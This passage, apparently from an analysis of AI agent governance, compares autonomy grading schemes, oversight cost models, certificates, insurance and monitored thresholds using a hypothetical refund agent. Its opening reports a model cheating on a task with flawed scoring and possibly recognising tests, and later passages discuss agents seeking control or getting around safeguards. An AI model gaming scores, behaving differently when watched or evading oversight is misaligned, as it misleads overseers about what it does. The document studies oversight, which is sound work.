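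Whether an agent is overeager or wants more control matters for oversight because the remedies differ. Giving an overeager agent an easy way to report that it is stuck may be enough, but that would do little to stop an agent that wants more control.

Fable 5.2's honesty is similarly ambiguous. On a benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that it almost never cheated in most environments. Its cheating rate averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. The model could dislike cheating, or it could recognise when it is being tested. It did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, which favours the second explanation. But the line about a benchmark may have hinted at what the user wanted, rather than warned the model that it was being watched. The post's title originally called the model paranoid, but peralice changed it after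 becoming less sure.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Because misbehaviour may depend on context, regulators have reason to favour certificates like those Feng and colleagues propose, which need renewal when an agent's tools or environment change. The kinds of cases an agent handles should count as part of that environment.

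### Whether oversight needs more than behaviour

One reply is that governance only needs to consider behaviour and its effects. On this view, a regulator who wants fewer wrong refunds doesn't need to know whether the agent truly has goals, as long as the wrong refunds can be counted.

This largely answers the worry about mistaking simple programs for agents. A script that pays the wrong people for a week needs as much supervision as an agent that does the same, because the effect on customers is the same. The remaining problem is practical, since a rater charmed by an agent's explanations may misjudge what it did.

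The other problems remain, because they concern behaviour and effects. A regulator who cares only about wrong refunds still needs to know whether a test predicts how many there will be in the shop. The number of errors a clerk catches is also an effect, and counting them would be a quicker way to expose a clerk who approves everything than asking who is formally in charge. Teams can cause harm that no member would cause alone, so the regulator would have to count effects for the whole group.

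A weaker form of the uncertainty about goals remains. While version 3 handles the same kinds of refund for the same kinds of customer, its record is probably the best guide to what it will do next. If the shop also lets it negotiate with suppliers, that record may be of little use, and the regulator will need some way to predict behaviour nobody has seen yet. A hypothesis about the agent's goal can help if it predicts what the agent does when circumstances change, even if it describes nothing inside the agent.

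Waiting to see an agent's effects is also acceptable only when those effects are small or reversible. A shop can learn from a few mistaken $50 refunds and recover the money. A company whose agent deletes the only copy of its customer database also learns how the agent behaves, but only after losing the records.

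## Whether a grade can decide how much oversight to require

The World Economic Forum holds that oversight of an agent should be proportional to its autonomy, according to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*. Most proposals to grade agents for governance make a similar argument, which depends on four claims:

- Deployed systems differ in how much agency they have.
- Inspectors can measure those differences consistently.
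- Systems with more agency pose more risk.
- Each grade has a suitable amount of oversight.

The three versions of the refund agent are enough to show that systems differ. The other claims are less secure.

### The refund agent's scores side by side

Two further schemes use scores to set the controls a system requires. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. A system falls in Tier 3 if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at Level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues. Tier 3 controls include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and possibly approval by the company board. Tier 1 calls for documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight.

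*Recursive Governance* (2026) scores impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The autonomy score is 1 if a human approves every action, 3 if a human reviews the log daily, and 4 if a human reviews only exceptions.

The last column of the table ranks the three versions from lowest to highest.

| Scale or measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 4 | 7 up to $200, 5 above | 7 or 8 | 1, then 2 and 3 close together |
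| SAE levels, applied to refunds | Near 2 | 4 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Feng and colleagues | 4, arguably 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 highest |
| Morris and colleagues | 4 or 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 highest |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | All equal |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.3 | A.4 | A.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy | E.2 | E.2 or E.3 | E.2 to E.4 | Depends on the inspector |
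| Cihon and colleagues: human in the loop | Lower or higher | Middle | Higher | Depends on the clerk's software |
| Safin and Balta: permissions | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 lowest |
| Assisted evaluation | 4 | 5 or 4 | 5 | Depends on the pass mark |
| Time horizon | Same | Same | Same | All equal |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | 0.76 bits | 0.76 bits | 0.76 bits | All equal |
| Share of refunded money a clerk approves | 100% | 53% | 0% | 1, 2, 3 |
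| High-risk under the EU's AI Act | No | No | No | All equal |
| *Recursive Governance*: autonomy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1, 3, 2 |
| *ARC* | Tier 2 or 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | 1 lowest or all equal |

Suppose a law required a yearly audit of every agent "at level 4 or above". The law could cover all three versions on Feng and colleagues' scale. It would cover versions 2 and 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, and only version 2 on the *Recursive Governance* scale.

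*Recursive Governance* ranks version 2 above version 3 because a manager eventually reads about every refund that version 3 pays, while nobody may ever look at a $150 refund from version 2. Feng and colleagues' ladder ranks them the other way, since a clerk can stop version 2's large refunds before they are paid. Which difference matters more depends largely on whether the shop can recover a wrong payment the next day.

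A law could settle disagreements between scales by using only one and defining its levels in detail, but raters would still disagree about particular systems, as they did when they scored the actions of AutoGen applications. ARC even seems to contradict its own rubric, which gives a 3 to full authority to execute transactions. Its table of typical systems gives agents that make payments a 1 on that dimension and puts them in Tier 2, although a single 3 would have moved them to Tier 3. ARC's examples of "autonomous agents", which are typically in Tier 3, include customer service agents that resolve tickets alone, so version 3 of the refund agent fits both this category and the Tier 2 category of agents that make payments. ARC advises users to score the particular system rather than rely on its type, and acknowledges that their interpretations will vary.

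### Whether more agency means more risk

Removing a person from a given deployment usually makes it riskier, because errors take effect before anyone sees them. But the more autonomous of two different deployments is not necessarily the riskier one, as Anthropic's risk and autonomy scores showed. The caption of its chart, which MarketNews reproduces, describes the corner where both scores are high as "sparsely populated but not empty".

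That corner may be sparse because people already keep humans involved in dangerous work. If so, accident records could be misleading about the effect of supervision. Suppose agents that check servers make one harmful error per 10,000 tasks without supervision. Agents that move chemicals make five with a supervisor and would make 50 without one. The unsupervised agents have the better record, but removing the supervisor from the chemical work would increase its errors tenfold. To learn what supervision achieves, a regulator would have to compare the same kind of work with and without it.

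Risk also depends on factors outside the system, such as its users, which no grade of the system covers. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. In Anthropic's own offices, Claude did much better after the company introduced better models and a second agent acting as "CEO". At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, probably because its new customers had learned to exploit it. A grade based on the software and its tools would have been the same in both offices.

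A rough proxy can be useful if it is easy to measure. Car insurers, for example, use a driver's age, although many young drivers are careful. But insurers can tell from claims records how well age predicts accidents, and regulators would need similar evidence before relying on a grade of agency.

### The circularity in autonomy grades

Suppose a law required human approval for any agent at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' ladder. Version 3 is at Level 5, so the shop has a clerk approve every refund. The agent is now at Level 4 or below, where the law doesn't require a clerk. The shop removes the clerk, and the agent returns to Level 5. The requirement keeps switching on and off because the grade depends on the supervision that the law is supposed to set.

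A lawyer would probably read such a law as a ban on Level 5. That reading is at least coherent, but the law would then ban every agent that works alone, including one that only checks whether a server is running.

A manager could make the opposite mistake with Version 1, which has a low grade on several scales because a clerk approves each refund. The manager might take the low grade as a sign of low risk and conclude that the clerk is unnecessary.

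Graded duties avoid the problem when they require something other than the supervision that the grade counts. For example, ARC's third-party validation doesn't change a system's autonomy score. An autonomy grade can therefore help determine what else a shop must do when no clerk checks its refunds, but it cannot determine whether a clerk should check them.

To decide how much oversight to require, a regulator can grade a system's reach and supervision separately. Reach is what the system can do, and supervision is how well people can see what it is doing and stop it. Cihon and colleagues already group their attributes this way, under impact and oversight. The regulator would grade the system's reach, decide how much supervision that reach needs, and then check whether the deployment has it.

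The separation fails if human involvement lowers the grade for reach. *Recursive Governance* has a separate impact score, but its benchmark for a 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation". Adding a clerk would lower both scores, and the circularity would return. The permission scales have a milder form of this problem. They rank version 1 below the others because its tools only save drafts, even though a clerk then pays those drafts.

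One remedy is to grade reach as though the clerk approved everything. All three versions then have the same reach, because each could lead to a refund of any size. A shop with a careful clerk should get credit for that care in the grade for supervision, where an inspector can test it.

### When a review is worth its cost

Once reach is separate, the regulator still has to decide how much supervision it needs. For a single refund, having a clerk check it first is worthwhile when

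error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the review

Suppose the agent is wrong in 0.5% of cases, the clerk catches 60% of its errors, and a wrong $200 refund loses the whole sum. Each review then saves 0.005 × 0.6 × $200, or $0.60 on average. If the clerk's time costs $1.50 per review, the review costs more than it saves. For a $5,000 loss, the same review saves $15 on average, ten times what it costs.

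The table shows the loss at which a $1.50 review breaks even. The 4% error rate is the one assumed for the refund agent in earlier examples, and the 13.6% figure is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers rejected.

| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | $500 |
| 4% | 60% | $62.50 |
| 0.5% | 13.6% | About $2,200 |
| 4% | 13.6% | About $276 |

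Version 2's $200 limit is therefore too low for the agent in the first row and too high for the agent in the second, although both would get the same autonomy grade. A careless clerk raises the break-even point, which appears to justify fewer reviews. But for large refunds, the shop would usually do better to improve the reviews than to stop them.

When a mistake would be very expensive, the agent's error rate hardly affects whether review is worthwhile. If a mistake would cost $10 million, a review that costs $1.50 per action and catches 60% of errors pays for itself unless the agent errs less than once in four million actions. No practical test could establish an error rate that low, so the company should require the review.

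The calculation also depends on whose losses count. If the agent wrongly refuses a $900 refund, the shop keeps $900 that it owes the customer. A shop that counted only its own losses would never pay a clerk to look for wrong refusals. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this kind of harm an externality of action. Such harm is the main reason a regulator cannot leave the calculation to the shop.

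Darapaneni and colleagues also allow for errors that spread. They write the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything when *h* exceeds *c* and nothing when it doesn't. If β is positive and *h* is below *c*, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*), up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5, that share is 78% when *h* is 0.3*c* and 8% when *h* is 0.8*c*.

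The model gives a reason why partial review can be better than reviewing every action or none. But Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. It also assumes that a review prevents all the harm and that all actions are alike, whereas a shop can review only its largest refunds.

Reviewing a sample can be worthwhile even when the average review costs more than it saves, because it can reveal a new fault. Suppose a software update makes 10% of the shop's 400 daily refunds wrong. At an average of $95 each, these errors cost $3,800 a day. Having a clerk check 20 random refunds a day costs $30. If the clerk catches 60% of the errors in the sample, the chance of noticing the fault is 71% on the first day (1 − 0.94²⁰) and 92% within two days.

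Darapaneni and colleagues limit total spending using Gordon and Loeb's result from information security that the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The limit sensibly discourages elaborate reviews of trivial actions, but it depends on assumptions about how spending reduces risk. A $5,000 refund with a 0.5% error rate has an expected loss of $25, so the limit would be about $9.25. A $10 review that prevents $15 of loss would exceed that limit but still be worthwhile.

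### Human oversight at machine speed

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, reviewing them all would take 500 people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. An agent that has to wait five minutes for permission to block an intruder may be useless, so the cost model should add the cost of that delay to the clerk's $1.50.

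People can still oversee a fast agent in other ways. The Singapore Consensus recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring, batch review and help from AI. A shop can also hold payments for an hour before sending them, which inconveniences customers only slightly and gives someone time to stop a faulty batch. A trading firm or a network defender usually can't delay its actions this way.

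People could also set limits in advance and have software check every action against them. The prototype in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* makes each decision in under 10 milliseconds on one machine. Such a check can enforce only rules someone has written. It would stop an unauthorised $250 refund, but it couldn't detect a dishonest $150 claim.

Regulators have the same problem with speed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that they mostly review information from companies after the fact, so oversight could become a formality. It proposes supervising systems while they run, possibly with the power to suspend them, and argues that this is feasible only with automation. It cites the Mills Review's recommendation that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority develop AI-enabled supervision. However, if the supervising AI resembles the agents it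 monitors, it may miss the same errors.

### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose that a government institute, a nonprofit or a company issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Minor updates could get a faster review at renewal.

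An independent test is a clear improvement on a vendor's own description. Other developers could also use the certificates when combining agents, for example to avoid building a team of Level 1 agents that all wait for instructions. But proof that version 3 operates at Level 5 doesn't show that Level 5 is acceptable for refunds. Feng and colleagues' best answer is that an autonomy case can be part of a safety case, a wider argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. The certificate would then establish one fact about how the agent involves people, and other evidence would have to show what happens when the agent is wrong.

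Deciding which changes are minor is also difficult. Raising version 2's limit from $200 to $20,000 changes one number and leaves the agent at Level 4. A certifier could require a full renewal whenever a change lets the agent do more without approval. Judging by the vending machine example, a new group of users should probably trigger a renewal too. A certificate would not shift responsibility in the UK, where regulators hold organisations responsible for their agents at every level of autonomy.

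### Ceilings and insurance premiums

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph propose mandatory tests before deployment, comparable to crash tests for cars, and limits on agency that vary by industry. They also want a ceiling that no developer may exceed, which they compare to emission standards and limits on nuclear material.

A ceiling on agency is only partly comparable to an emission standard, which limits the harmful substance itself, because agency is at most one cause of harm. A highly agentic program that can only play a video game is less dangerous than a simple script that controls a power station. A group of agents could also exceed the ceiling together while each stayed below it.

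The case for a ceiling is stronger when a single accident could be catastrophic. Society cannot wait for a record of such accidents, so a crude limit may be worth having even if it blocks some harmless systems. The EU uses the computing power used in training as a rough threshold for similar reasons. But computing power can be counted, whereas nobody has yet validated Boddy and Joseph's measures of agency.

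Their insurance proposal depends less on accurate measures. Insurers would charge more for highly agentic systems in sensitive fields unless the operators added safeguards. Boddy and Joseph point out that insurers pushed carmakers to adopt airbags. An insurer can start with a rough estimate and correct it as claims arrive, and it will stop using an agency score if the spending limit predicts claims better. A lower premium could also give the shop a reason to keep the clerk.

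Insurance works poorly for harms that rarely lead to claims, such as wrongly refused refunds of $15. Shared models are a larger problem, because premiums based on each shop's agent alone would not reflect the risk of many shops losing money at once. If 10,000 insured shops used the same model and a faulty update cost each of them $50,000 over a weekend, the insurers would owe $500 million.

### Monitored thresholds

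Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, object that fixed categories become outdated as people change how they use a system. They propose continuously monitoring three things: who really makes the decisions, how far the system runs without people, and who is responsible for the results. A system that crosses a threshold on any of these would get different oversight, for example when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, or when an advisory system starts, in practice, to make the decisions.

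Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often doctors override a diagnostic system. If doctors almost never do, the system may have gained authority that nobody formally gave it. The shop could track version 1 in the same way. If its clerk rejects 4% of drafts in January and 0.2% in June, the agent may have improved, or the clerk may have stopped reading the drafts. The shop could plant errors in some drafts to find out which. If the clerk still catches most of them, the shop could consider fewer reviews, but if not, it needs better reviews.

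Monitoring would catch changes that a one-time grade misses, but rules that keep changing are hard to follow. Engin and Hand recognise this and warn against thresholds that react to noise. They would keep fixed categories, such as the EU's risk tiers, as a baseline and use monitoring to adjust oversight within them. They compare their approach to lending, where banks score borrowers continuously and move the cut-off as the economy changes. But a bank moves its cut-off according to how much risk it wants to take. A shop with the same freedom could relax its threshold whenever clerks became expensive, so someone outside the shop should control that threshold.

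Engin and Hand acknowledge that it is difficult to place a system on their dimensions. Auditors can calculate a rejection rate, but they have no such number for who is responsible, and two auditors could easily disagree about when responsibility has become too diffuse.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents at the top level of their scale, which write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", should not exist, however much oversight they have. At lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can block dangerous connections. An agent that writes its own code may get around a safeguard in a way its developers never thought to test. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify this risk.

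They support the argument with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error. The case is good evidence for keeping a human decision before an irreversible and catastrophic act, but much weaker evidence about a coding agent in a sandbox, where the worst result may be a few hours of lost work.

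Mitchell and colleagues' analysis is more mixed than their conclusion. They find that greater autonomy increases risks to safety, security and privacy, but also find potential gains in efficiency, assistance and relevance. Feng and colleagues add that an agent might reasonably work alone in a closed environment that keeps its actions from affecting the outside world, or on work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. Mitchell and colleagues could accept the closed environment as a predefined constraint. For complex work, they would still want a person to be able to refuse, since a user who cannot follow the work cannot tell whether it has gone wrong.

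Mitchell and colleagues also consider the argument that AGI would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They answer that humans should keep some control over AGI too. They disagree with Feng and colleagues less than the title of their paper suggests, because even Feng and colleagues' Level 5 includes an emergency off-switch.

A ban based on writing code would not cover version 3 of the refund agent, which pays refunds of any size without supervision but writes no code. It might also cover ordinary coding agents, depending on how a court read "beyond predefined constraints". A narrower rule that forbids an agent to change its own permissions, spending limits or off-switch would keep the best part of the argument. An inspector could test that rule without first grading the agent's overall autonomy.

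### Duties based on uses and actions

Some proposals base oversight on what could go wrong instead of how autonomous the agent is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recommends more evidence and oversight as the risk of a deployment rises, with formal safety analysis and independent testing for clinical systems and infrastructure control. It notes that an agent in an industrial control loop and one that drafts clinical notes for a doctor to sign need very different oversight arrangements, and that both may be adequate. A grade can at most indicate how much oversight a system needs, and someone who knows the work has to choose what kind.

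*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) applies this idea to software. It rates a change by its impact, the sensitivity of its data and whether it is reversible. For the most serious changes, a person must approve the approach before the coding agent writes any code. For mid-rated changes, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release. Low-impact changes go through automatically and are monitored afterwards. Because the rating doesn't depend on human involvement, adding a reviewer can't lower it, which avoids the circularity.

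*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets duties for individual actions. Low-risk reading needs only narrow permissions and a log, while payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions need fresh approval from the owner. This suits general-purpose agents better than rules based on a system's purpose, like the EU's, because the same rule covers a payment whether a shop's agent or a personal assistant makes it. But it would require approval for every $15 refund, which the cost model suggests is wasteful. A rule that took account of the amount would help. The paper leaves open how many approval prompts are appropriate.

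The main objection to ignoring autonomy is that supervision can disappear without triggering any duty. If the shop moves from version 1 to version 3, a purpose-based rule would treat the two versions alike because the agent is still "issuing refunds". A defender of such rules can reply that the rule should state the required supervision directly, for example that a person must approve any refund above $500 before payment. Version 3 would then break the rule whatever its grade. To enforce this, the regulator needs a record of who approved what, which is much easier to measure than agency.

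### What happens once a grade has consequences

A company can often lower its system's autonomy grade by having someone click "approve". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* tries to prevent this by placing a system in the tier for human approval of every material action only if the approval log shows that the approvals are substantive. Requiring approval in the software is not enough. A company could still fake the log by having a clerk wait ten seconds and change a comma before approving. A test of whether the clerk catches planted errors is harder to fake if an outside inspector chooses the errors.

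Coarse tiers can also remove the reason to keep good supervision. Version 2 is already in ARC's Tier 3, so a shop that dismissed its clerk and switched to version 3 would stay in the same tier. The justification for ARC's rule is that no number of low-risk properties should make up for a high-risk one. That is a good reason not to average the scores, but a separate duty for each dimension would satisfy the same principle and still give the shop a reason to keep its clerk.

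Splitting a system into several agents can also lower its grade. ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so version 3 would keep its tier if it were divided into agents that read, calculate and pay, because the paying agent could still execute transactions. But the rule would not account for the combined reach of ten agents that each serve one department and together cover the whole company. Each could score 2 for the scale of potential harm, although the group deserves a 3. The Singapore Consensus recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating the agents keep oversight of the whole chain.

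Splitting an agent into several can also make the work worse. In a simple model by Darapaneni and colleagues, each handoff between agents loses 3% of what remains of the user's intent, so about 14% is lost after five handoffs and 26% after ten. The 3% is illustrative, but a rule that rewarded companies for dividing their agents could lower the agents' grades while increasing their errors.

Permissions may also widen gradually without anyone trying to avoid a rule. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* cites an April 2026 account by Saxena of financial firms that relaxed confirmation requirements step by step, until a cautious pilot had the authority of a high-risk system. Saxena writes that "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". If the shop raised version 2's $200 limit by 25% each quarter, the limit would be almost $1,200 after two years,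 though no single increase would look like a new system.

Some of that widening may be justified. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements when an agent has proved reliable. This differs from drift because someone looks at the evidence and takes responsibility for the change. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* suggests making the limit part of a formal policy that only a higher authority can change. The shop's manager could then propose a $500 limit, but someone else would have to approve it, and the record would show who did.

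If duties apply only to graded agents, a company's easiest option may be never to grade its agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore has a separate status for agents without a profile. A firm that finds such an agent must fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or document that it has accepted a high risk.
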